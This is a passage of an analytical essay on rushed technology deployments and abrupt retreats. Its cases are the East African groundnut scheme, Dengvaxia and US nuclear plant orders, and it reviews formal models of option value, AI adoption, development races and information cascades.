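# Technologies deployed in haste under political or competitive pressure: historical cases, outcomes and what they imply for AI

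## What counts as a rushed deployment followed by an abrupt retreat

Governments and companies sometimes put a technology into wide use before anyone can know how it behaves at that scale, then halt it or cut it back within a few years. In January 1947, for example, the British Cabinet approved the East African groundnut scheme, a plan to turn 3.21 million acres of bush, mostly in Tanganyika (the mainland of today's Tanzania), into mechanised peanut fields. The planners skipped a pilot project, partly to save time. By early 1951 the operators had withdrawn with less than 7 percent of the area cleared, and the state wrote off nearly £36 million, according to Esselborn's *Environment, Memory, and the Groundnut Scheme* (2013).

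Four tests pick out the pattern:

1. **Wide use came before evidence could arrive.** The yardstick is the feedback delay, meaning the time between deploying a unit and learning whether it works and is safe. A deployment is rushed if its schedule leaves no room for that delay.
2. **Somebody was under identifiable pressure.** Political pressure comes from a government's deadline, target, budget or reputation. Competitive pressure comes from fear that a rival firm, laboratory or country will get there first.
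3. **A small-scale test was missing, too small or ignored.** A small-scale test is a trial, pilot or demonstration unit whose results arrive before the commitment to wide use.
4. **Retrenchment followed within a few years.** Retrenchment is an abrupt halt, withdrawal or large cut, as opposed to gradual replacement by something better.

The first test can't require complete evidence, because some effects only show up in wide use. It should be whether the planners went ahead without evidence they could have had. David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology, described a "dilemma of control", in which a technology is easiest to change while nobody knows its effects and hard to change once they are clear. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reviews his work. Pressure doesn't prove error either, since a deadline sometimes reflects a real emergency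 in which delay would lead to deaths. The length of "a few years" also has to depend on the technology. The American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 stopped within three months, while the American rush to order nuclear power plants grew and collapsed over some fifteen years.

### What the tests leave out

A financial bubble can fund a rushed deployment, but the collapse in prices that follows does not by itself count as a retreat from the technology. Investors can lose everything on a technology that works as its engineers promised, and the equipment often stays in use after the shares have crashed.

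Projects cancelled before use fail the first test. British politicians took to calling any expensive disappointment "a new groundnut scheme", and Esselborn's examples include the Blue Streak ballistic missile. Britain abandoned the missile during development, so it never entered wide use and there was nothing to withdraw.

The retreat from asbestos came far too slowly. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the sharp, glass-like particles in asbestos dust were injuring people. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* sets out to explain why the American ban on ongoing uses came decades after scientists knew that the mineral caused cancer.

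Wartime crash programmes that met their aim are the hardest cases to distinguish from a rushed deployment followed by an abrupt retreat. In 1940, US Army Signal Corps laboratories built eighteen radar sets on what people then called a "crash" basis, bypassing normal procurement. Such a programme can pass the first three tests and fail only the fourth, because the equipment works and nobody wants to withdraw it. Most of the difficulty in drawing lessons from these cases arises because the first three tests describe how people behaved, while the fourth depends on how things turned out.

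### A clear fit and a doubtful one

The groundnut scheme passes all four tests. The plan was based on nine weeks of fieldwork and called for 600,000 acres of peanuts in the second year, by which time the fields could have produced at most one harvest. The pressure was political. Britain was short of cooking fats, and the Labour government wanted a showpiece for state-led development. Ministers gave the scheme to the Ministry of Food rather than the Colonial Office, which they thought "too slow to move". Esselborn reports that, for small-scale evidence, the experts relied mainly on aerial surveys and on digging up one-fortieth of an acre of locally grown peanuts. They chose dry Kongwa as the first site despite the rainfall records and the advice of Tanganyika's governor.

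The planners' argument for skipping the pilot, which the Labour MP Ian Mikardo put to Parliament in 1950, was that digging up a cabbage patch teaches you little about farming 100,000 acres. This was partly right. A pilot of a few hundred acres would not have revealed the congestion at the port of Dar es Salaam, or how hard it would be to keep a huge fleet of second-hand tractors running. But it would probably have revealed two problems that were together enough to make the scheme uneconomic: the soil wore out standard ploughshares in five hours, and yields were 540 pounds an acre where the plan assumed 750.

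The retreat was abrupt but came later than it might have. Esselborn writes that the minister responsible, John Strachey, and the scheme's managers put more effort into hiding the extent of the trouble than into fixing it, at least until the general election of February 1950. The political pressure that had hurried the scheme's start also delayed its end. The law that founded the operating corporation limited borrowing to £55 million, and this limit finally triggered the retreat. It was in effect a stopping rule (a condition set in advance that pauses or ends a deployment), although Parliament may have meant it only as a budget cap.

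Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, is a doubtful case. The Philippine health department launched it in schools in April 2016 (*Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery*). By November 2017 more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose (Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2019, *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*). That month the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine raised the risk of severe dengue in children who had never had the disease, and the government suspended the programme.

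The Dengvaxia case clearly involved a retreat. The third test is harder to apply, because the vaccine had gone through two late-stage trials in ten countries. The trials had one narrow weakness, which was that researchers took blood before vaccination from only a subset of the children. When vaccinated children aged two to five showed an excess of hospital admissions that was not statistically significant, nobody could tell whether their age or the lack of an earlier dengue infection explained it. Regulators licensed the vaccine for children aged nine and over, where no excess had appeared. The first test is partly met, because the added risk emerged only about two years after the first dose and the school programme began while the five-year follow-up was still running.

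The evidence of political pressure comes mostly from politicians. The chairman of the Senate's investigating committee saw "apparent haste" to buy the vaccine before President Aquino's term ended in 2016, according to ABS-CBN News' *Dengvaxia timeline shows apparent haste in vaccine approval* (2018). The Philippine Star's *House panels clear Noy on Dengvaxia* (2018) reports that two House committees cleared Aquino but found "undue haste", and that they did not conclusively find that the vaccine had caused the reported deaths. Pressure therefore looks likely, but the case as a whole is a partial fit, and a strict reader could leave it off the list.

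### Two senses of "failure", and mistaken retreats

A rushed deployment can fail because the technology is wrong for its purpose or because a sound technology is rolled out badly. Mechanised peanut farming at Kongwa failed for the first reason. A slower rollout would not have brought more rain, and the main benefit of a pilot would have been to end the project before much money was spent. Dengvaxia failed for the second reason. It protected children who had already had dengue, and the mistake was giving it to everyone without first testing for past infection. Better evidence would have changed who got the vaccine and when.

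Some of the groundnut land was useful even after the scheme closed. The Royal African Society's *Developing African agriculture* (2020) describes cattle farming at Kongwa and smallholders elsewhere making a good living from tobacco and cashew nuts. This seems to conflict with Esselborn's figure that almost nine-tenths of the cleared land had gone out of cultivation by 1955. The difference might be partly because pasture was not counted as cultivated land and because the smallholders succeeded later.

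A retreat can itself be a mistake, and the Dengvaxia case shows how to check. Flasche and colleagues estimate that the vaccination programme would avert about ten severe dengue cases for each one it caused. Their estimate can be reproduced for 100 vaccinated children, 85 of whom have had dengue before. One unit is the five-year risk of severe dengue for an unvaccinated child who has never had dengue. In the trials, an unvaccinated child with a past infection had a risk of 2.76 units, and the vaccine cut that by 84 percent. For a child with no past infection, the vaccine raised the risk by 132 percent. Across the 100 children, vaccination therefore prevents about 197 units of risk and adds about 20.

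- Risk removed: 85 × 2.76 × 0.84 ≈ 197 units
- Risk added: 15 × 1.32 ≈ 20 units

The ratio is about ten to one. It would be about four to one if only 70 percent of the children had had dengue, the lowest share at which the World Health Organization recommended the vaccine.

These point estimates are highly uncertain. In the trials, the relative risk of severe dengue for never-infected children aged nine to sixteen was 2.44 (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 12.56). The estimates also assume that one dose has the same effect as three, although about half the children had received only one.

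If the central figures are roughly right, withholding the vaccine from similar children meant more severe dengue overall. Suspending it was still defensible, because the vaccine harmed healthy children whose parents had not been warned, and the World Health Organization came to recommend testing children before vaccinating them. But the suspension and the political controversy around it also caused harm beyond dengue. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* reports that general vaccination rates plummeted, which helped outbreaks of measles and polio to spread. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the suspension from that of Sanofi's announcement or the press coverage.

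### Selection on the outcome, and hindsight

If cases are chosen using all four tests, every rushed deployment in the collection will have ended in retreat, because the fourth test excludes the rest. This is selection on the outcome. Studying only cases that ended badly hides how often the same behaviour ended well. The numbers in the table are invented, on the assumption that every disaster leads to an inquiry and nothing else does.

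| Outcome | 100 rushed deployments | 100 patient deployments | Seen by a reader of inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasted and did the job | 85 | 70 | 0 |
| Came too late to do much good | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Ended in disaster | 15 | 5 | 20 |

In this invented world, haste triples the risk of disaster, to 15 percent. Someone who reads the inquiries may conclude that haste usually ends in disaster, because 15 of the 20 disasters they cover involved haste. Haste also produces more deployments that work, because patience has drawbacks that no inquiry examines. Which policy is better depends on how bad a disaster is compared with a delay.

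Now suppose there had been 300 rushed deployments, still with 15 disasters. The risk would be 5 percent for both rushed and patient deployments, so haste would make no difference, but the reader would still have the same 20 reports.

Political scientists call this selection on the dependent variable. Geddes (1990) gives an example in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept labour under tight control, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth within East Asia but 7 percent in the wider sample, where more repression went with slightly slower growth. She cautioned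 that such a simple test could not refute the theory, since other variables might be masking a real effect.

Case studies still have some value despite this criticism. *Insights and Pitfalls* accepts that selection bias is a problem for qualitative work, but finds that the critics are themselves confused about what the outcome is and which cases make a proper comparison. The choice of cases still matters a great deal. In simulations by Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), some rules for choosing cases led to valid causal conclusions much more reliably than others.

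Hindsight is a separate problem that adding successful cases doesn't fix. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes an experiment in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a British campaign in Nepal in 1814. Some students read only the account, while others also read one of four possible endings, presented as the true one. In all 24 comparisons, students who read an ending rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students told that the British had won put the chance of that outcome at 57 percent, compared with 34 percent among those who read only the account. In a second experiment, students tried to answer as if they did not know the ending but still overestimated what they would have known.

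Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The size of this well-known bias is therefore less certain than people may assume.

A historian can guard against hindsight by counting only warnings written before the decision. The rainfall records for Kongwa and Deane's 1898 report meet that standard. A 1934 remark by Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, does not. He wrote that people had "badly missed" chances to prevent asbestos disease, but he was, in his own words, "looking back in the light of present knowledge" (quoted in Gee and Greenberg, *Asbestos*). Even dated warnings are an incomplete record, because sceptics also warn against deployments that go well, and hardly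 anyone goes back to collect those warnings.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that haste is a reasonable choice for each actor under stated assumptions, even in some cases where everyone would be better off waiting. They do not establish how often those assumptions hold. Reconstructions of single decisions from minutes and memoranda protect best against hindsight bias because they establish what people knew on a given date, but one case is not enough to estimate how common an outcome is. Industry records of orders, cancellations and costs can be used for that because they usually include successes as well as failures, though they seldom reveal motives.

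Public inquiries can often compel witnesses and obtain documents that no historian would get. But they start after something has gone wrong, and their members may hold grudges. Senator Leila de Lima attacked the Philippine Senate's Dengvaxia findings for "an abundance of malice and an absence of objectivity", in a statement the Senate released as *Dengvaxia Report, Distorted Facts* (2018). An inquiry's documents and dates are usually more reliable than its conclusions about who was to blame.

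Statistical studies can compare rushed projects with unrushed ones across hundreds of cases, but urgent projects tend to differ from the rest in other ways too, so some of the apparent effect of haste may be due to the emergency itself. Fast deployments that lasted are essential because they fill the top row of the table, but people tend to pick the famous ones, which selects on the outcome just as picking famous failures does. The record of AI systems is short, and much of it comes from the companies that built them. It can show quick failures and withdrawals, but a harm that takes ten years to become apparent would not be in it yet.

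## Why decision-makers deploy before they know: the formal models

Skipping a pilot can be a reasonable choice for the person who makes it, even if it looks foolish in hindsight, as it does for the groundnut planners. Economists and technology policy researchers have four main explanations for such choices. The losses from waiting may exceed the value of what is learned, a rival may deploy first, adopters may copy one another, and a technology may become hard to change before anyone sees that it needs changing.

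### Waiting and option value

Suppose a product yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would cause a harm of 60 in the first period of full use. Everyone would then know about the flaw, and the seller would withdraw the product. The seller could instead spend the first period on a pilot, which produces no benefit or harm but reveals any flaw.

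- Full use now: 10 − (0.2 × 60) + (0.8 × 10) = 6
- Pilot first: 0 + (0.8 × 10) = 8

The second period is worth 8 either way, so running the pilot means giving up 10 of benefit to avoid 12 of expected harm. Someone who waited without learning anything would face the same gamble a period later, with an expected result of −2, and would do better to drop the product. The pilot's whole value therefore comes from the information it provides. This is option value, the gain from keeping a decision open until more evidence arrives.

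The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), who considered irreversible development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A decision-maker who expects to learn more about the land's value should put extra weight on preserving it, even if they are not averse to risk. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Finance has its own concept of option value for investments that a firm can't reverse, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two are related.

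In the example, the seller can withdraw the product but can't undo the 60 of harm. If the seller couldn't withdraw it either, and the flaw caused another 60 of harm in the second period, full use now would be worth −4.

Small changes to the example make haste the better choice. If waiting carries a probability q of losing the market to a rival, the pilot is worth 8 × (1 − q), and haste is worth more once q exceeds 25 percent. A deadline has the same effect as a rival. A minister who sees a 30 percent chance that the next government will cancel an untested programme has a reason to skip the pilot. When a rival takes the market, much of the loss may not be a loss to society, because customers can still buy the rival's product.

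Suppose the firm bears only half the harm. Full use now is then worth 10 − (0.2 × 30) + 8 = 12 to the firm, more than the pilot's 8, even without a rival. The same is true for any firm that bears less than five-sixths of the harm: full use now is worth more to it than the pilot. In this example, a fairly modest gap in liability is enough to make a firm deploy in haste, though discussions of haste focus mostly on competition.

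Haste can also be right for everyone. If the product yielded 15 a period, the pilot would give up 15 to avoid 12, so waiting would be a mistake. A pilot that misses the flaw more than one time in five is also worth less than full use now, because it delays the benefit and often fails to prevent the harm. Mikardo made this kind of claim in his cabbage-patch defence of the groundnut planners.

### Does learning come from time or from use?

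The weak point of the option-value argument is its assumption that people can learn while they wait. Two models of AI adoption lead to opposite advice mostly because they differ on this point.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. Society learns about this risk only as time passes, and wider use does not speed up the learning. If μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) as long as no disaster occurs. In this model, the best policy is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where damage would be smallest.

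As an illustration, they set μ at 20 percent and λ at 5 percent a year, and assume that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Under their adoption rule, the same figures imply that the first sector should switch after about 18 years in the 0.6-point case and 9 years in the 1.8-point case, so adoption of the faster-improving technology should start sooner but finish later.

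That counterintuitive result arises because damage grows with the technology's power, and because fast growth puts most of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of it. The result holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. When damages are small, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt too soon because they count only their own share of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, because adopters may suffer least in the sectors where the technology does society the most harm. A uniform tax can delay adoption but can't correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They stress that the results depend on parameters nobody knows well.

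Joshua Gans, another economist, changed the learning assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nobody learns anything by waiting. If adoption is reversible, it can be right to adopt fully even when the expected short-term harm exceeds the benefit, because people learn from using AI whether to continue.

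The worked example shows how. Without a pilot that can reveal the flaw, the choice is between full use, worth 6, and never using the product, worth 0. For a single period, the product is worth using only if the chance of a flaw is below one in six. With a second period to benefit from the lesson, the limit rises to two in seven, or about 29 percent. (The draft's general formula for this limit has a minus sign where its own payoff equation gives a plus. The figure here uses the plus.)

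The table compares Gans's results for the first period with what would happen if no learning were possible. Optimists are people who would adopt the technology given their current beliefs, and pessimists are those who would not.

| Source of learning | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| Laboratory or passing time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

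Each assumption is true of some harms. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans replies that laboratory tests can detect direct effects but not how people will behave once a technology is widespread. The groundnut scheme had both types of problem, and it would have been sensible to check the soil and yields on a small plot before expanding enough to risk congestion at the port. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans similarly recommends more small-scale experiments rather than a pause.

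Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a technology can expand in each period, which regulators revise as evidence arrives. The firm in their model gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. If such a firm goes slower than the cap, it probably has private reasons for caution, and society benefits from letting it. A cap is therefore enough, and among the policies they consider it gives the best worst-case guarantee. But this result assumes that the regulator wants what society wants, which may not hold when the government itself is in a hurry, as it was in the groundnut scheme.

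### Races

Fear of a rival can make everyone less careful than any of them would like. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the standard simple model, with AI in mind, though they suggest that it applies to other technology races. It has these parts:

- There are n teams, and each has a capability c drawn at random between 0 and μ. (This μ has nothing to do with the probability in the last model.) A high μ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking.
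- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution costs speed.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), and all the teams end up at that level of safety. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

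The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
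| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams always raises the risk. More teams usually raise it too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities never lowers the risk in this model, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a specific reason to skimp on safety.

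The model's biggest simplification is that each team chooses once, so no team can respond to a rival's choices or slow down after a near miss. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of the safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

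For a rough calculation, suppose that all-out racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year, and that safety advances at half the top speed of development. Both firms are then better off with mutual restraint than with mutual racing only if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to at least 5 percent a year. Firms act on the risk they believe in, so a firm that underestimates the danger will race in conditions where a better-informed one would pause.

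Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. In their model of a long contest, a firm that sees a rival speed up can respond, which makes cheating less attractive. Armstrong and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite result because they model a single choice, in which knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to gamble.

More recent models quantify the effects of racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, they pass through a critical period of AI development in 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on research effort. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and about 4 percent under the rule. If one laboratory slows down alone, the effect is much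 smaller, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing would produce the assumed research effort. The comparison with 69 months is the model's result. If the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest would produce the assumed speed. The mechanism, in which each laboratory gets the full advantage of its own speed but carries only part of the danger, seems more reliable than the figures. Because of this mechanism, safety audits that leave speed unregulated do not slow the race in the model.

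In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), slower development increases total risk if existing systems are dangerous every month and safety research adds nothing, because people are exposed for longer. The paper cites a related result by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in which faster development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself unsafe.

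Models of rivalry between countries use similar elements. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players and takes the speed of safety learning as given, which it lists among its limitations. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose whether to race or pause based on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology and uncertainty about the technology itself. It argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

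Most commercial failures mainly hurt the company responsible and its customers, so a shared catastrophe describes them poorly. A game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) is closer to these failures. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves raise the chance that the company loses everything it has earned. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race of this type, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe move more often. Players also tended to match their rival's previous move. The level of risk had no clear effect in the same regressions, which fits poorly with models in which players weigh the danger carefully.

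### Information cascades

A race requires rivals, but copying can produce a rush even among firms that don't compete, such as electricity companies serving different regions. This can happen through an information cascade, in which each adopter copies earlier ones and ignores its own doubts. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out the theory in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

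In a simple version, a technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and firms decide in turn whether to adopt it. Each firm has private evidence, perhaps from its own engineers, that is right 70 percent of the time. A firm can see what earlier firms decided, but not what evidence they had or how the technology is performing.

The first firm follows its own evidence. The second does the same if its evidence agrees with the first firm's decision, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both adopt, the third firm should put the chance that the technology is good at 75 percent before looking at its own evidence. Unfavourable evidence would lower that to only 57 percent, so the third firm adopts regardless of its evidence. The fourth firm knows this, so it learns nothing from the third firm's decision and also adopts regardless. The same is true of every later firm, so three hundred adoptions justify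 no more confidence than the first two.

With these numbers, the firms settle on the wrong choice about 25 percent of the time, although pooling the private evidence of a hundred firms would almost always give the right answer. The firms can adopt a bad technology or reject a good one. If the first two firms happen to reject a good technology, every later firm rejects it too, and none of them learns that it was good.

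The theory predicts sudden reversals because the public's confidence is much lower than the number of adopters suggests. If a public report of trouble is no more reliable than one firm's private evidence, confidence falls from 75 to 57 percent, and the next firm with doubts of its own refuses to adopt. A report that is right 90 percent of the time cuts confidence from 75 to 25 percent, and then even a firm with favourable evidence refuses. One accident can therefore stop a run of several hundred adoptions even if it is not especially informative. Firms that have already adopted will pull out only if withdrawing costs less than carrying on.

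Cascades are difficult to prove. A run of orders followed by a run of cancellations could also come from good shared information that later changed, from a supplier's temporary discounts, or from managers who expect less blame for a mistake that everyone made. The simple version of the model also assumes that results stay hidden. Once adopters can see how the technology works for others, they should soon abandon a wrong choice, so cascades are mainly a risk where the feedback delay is long.

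### Collingridge and inflexible technology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge described the dilemma of control, in which a technology becomes hard to change after adoption because people build factories, training and habits around it before its effects are clear. In the extreme case, called lock-in, early adoption makes switching to a better alternative too costly. Light-water nuclear reactors are a common example.

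Collingridge, who did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, advised decision-makers to assume that they would be wrong and to prefer choices whose errors are quick to detect and cheap to correct. *The Management of Scale* (1992) attributes a technology's inflexibility to large units, long construction times, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Long construction times delay the first results, and large units leave fewer chances to learn before the money is spent.

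Engineers nevertheless have a good reason to build large plants. *Scaling and Learning in Nuclear Energy* (Spinrad, 1980) describes a rule of thumb that a plant's capital cost grows with the two-thirds power of its output, because the material needed depends on surface area while output depends on volume. By this rule, a plant ten times the size costs 54 percent less per unit of capacity. Repetition also cuts costs by a roughly constant proportion each time the number of units built doubles.

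Ten small plants with the same total capacity as one large plant show how the two effects compare. If each doubling of the number of small plants built cuts the cost of the next one by 20 percent, an illustrative figure, the tenth costs about the same per unit of capacity as the large plant. The ten together cost about 36 percent more, and the extra money buys nine opportunities to correct a mistake. Whether that is worth paying depends on how likely a serious mistake is. Spinrad also notes that very large plants bring delays and management problems that the rule of thumb leaves out, which would narrow the gap.

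The dilemma is a rather loose prediction because it doesn't specify when a technology becomes hard to change. It can also become an excuse, since the claim that "nobody could have known" is often false. The Kongwa rainfall records, for example, existed before anyone cleared any land. Flexibility also has drawbacks, since a government that insisted on it everywhere would build few railways or dams.

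### Growth during the feedback delay

A simple formula shows how far deployment can run ahead of evidence. If the number of units in use doubles every d months, and each unit's results take L months to appear, then deployment grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during the delay. With a two-year delay, the factors are:

| Doubling time | Growth before the first results |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 times |
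| 12 months | 4 times |
| 6 months | 16 times |
| 3 months | 256 times |

At a doubling time of six months, about 94 percent of the units in use when the first results arrive have been observed for less than the full two years. Halving the feedback delay has the same effect on this share as doubling the doubling time. Deployment will more than double before results come in unless the doubling time is at least as long as the delay. Real growth slows as a market fills up, so the formula applies best to the early years, when people also know least.

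A clean record can't rule out small risks. If n independent trials produce no trouble, the true risk per trial could still be as high as about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from finding the risk p that would leave only a 5 percent chance of seeing no trouble in n trials. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately 3/n when p is small. A pilot with 3,000 trouble-free users is therefore compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per user, which would mean about a thousand people harmed among a million users.

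The rule assumes that the trials resemble later use and last long enough for harm to appear. It also applies separately to each type of user, so the large number of participants in Dengvaxia's trials was little reassurance about the risk to children who had never had dengue.

Suppose a product harms 1 user in 2,000, the harm takes 18 months to appear, and 3,000 people use it at the start. The chance that none of these 3,000 will be harmed is 22 percent. If use doubles every three months, 192,000 people will have the product by the time the first group's results are known, and about 96 of them will eventually be harmed. If use had doubled only once in those 18 months, about 3 people would be harmed.

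Complete evidence about very rare harms is hard to get before deployment because ordinary pilots are too small. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 100,000, researchers need about 300,000 users. This supports Gans's argument that some learning requires real use. It also favours a staged release, in which a technology is deployed to successively larger groups, with a decision at each stage about whether to continue. But the stages help only if each one lasts at least as long as the feedback delay.

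### When haste and retreat should recur

The models disagree about how fast to go, but between them they identify circumstances in which decision-makers should keep deploying too early, even if they are intelligent and have read about earlier failures:

- The people who decide receive most of the gain and bear clearly less than all of the harm.
- Waiting has a private cost, because a rival may take the market or a political opportunity may close. Closely matched rivals make this worse when cutting corners buys a lot of speed.
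- Adopters can see one another's decisions long before they can see the results.
- Deployment doubles faster than evidence arrives.
- A pilot would be slow, or would miss much of what matters at full scale.

These conditions explain haste, but an abrupt retreat also requires that bad news become public and that withdrawal be feasible. Where evidence emerges slowly and many people depend on the technology, the models imply lock-in and a late retreat, as happened with asbestos. Where evidence arrives quickly and withdrawal is easy, haste does little damage and may be the best way to learn. A rush followed by a sudden halt should be most common between these extremes, in technologies that spread for a few years before their faults show but that a government or company can still withdraw.

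One failure does not necessarily prevent another. A company that loses money on a rushed product learns about that product, but it may still face the same liability, rivals and delay in feedback. A minister's successor faces another election. Under these models, changing the incentives or shortening the feedback delay should do more to prevent another failure than telling people to be careful.

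## The rush to order nuclear power plants in the United States, 1963 to 1978

American electricity companies placed their first private order for a full-scale nuclear plant in 1963. Over the next twelve years they ordered another 222 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, equal to more than 200 large reactors. They then almost stopped ordering and cancelled much of that capacity. The industry's records cover both plants that ran for decades and plants that were never finished.

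Utilities had ordered 70 GW of nuclear capacity before the first full-scale plants came into service, according to *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the US Department of Energy (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016). They committed to almost a third of their total orders without results from any plant of the size they were buying.

### Selling reactors below cost

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power, subsidised small demonstration reactors from 1955. By 1962 the most promising type was the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant. But small reactors produced expensive electricity, and utilities would not risk their own money on large ones. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy therefore earmarked $20 million to help build two commercial-size plants, San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee. These plants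 could have been the trial the industry needed, but by the time they entered commercial service in 1968, utilities had ordered more than 60 reactors.

The manufacturers' prices were the main reason nobody waited. In December 1963, General Electric (GE) agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt of capacity, with no subsidy. According to Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee had cost their buyers about $180 per kilowatt even after the subsidy, and coal plants cost $110 to $160. Nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal, so at GE's price a reactor was the cheaper choice for Oyster Creek. GE sold it on a turnkey contract, a fixed-price sale in which the supplier bears the risk of cost overruns. Westinghouse soon offered similar terms, and the two companies sold 14 turnkey plants before they stopped in mid-1966.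 (Some sources count 13, because one contract had a capped price instead of a fixed one.)

Both companies lost heavily. Montgomery and Quirk compare the costs that utilities reported for 13 of these plants, $1.25 billion in all, with a 1974 AEC estimate that building them had cost $2.33 billion. By those figures, the utilities paid a little over half of what the plants cost to build, and the manufacturers lost nearly $1.1 billion. Montgomery and Quirk call the estimates educated guesses at best, but company executives also indicated in letters that losses were about $1 billion.

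The manufacturers may not have planned to lose this money. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes the contracts as "loss leaders", offered by a corporation rich enough to absorb overruns in return for a leading position in a new market. In a common version of this story, GE expected to lose money on Oyster Creek and to break even by the third plant as its engineers gained experience. Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the losses were planned, because most of the causes Westinghouse gave for its overruns appeared after the contracts had ended. Labour costs, for example, had been rising by about 5 percent a year and began rising by 30 percent a year in 1967.

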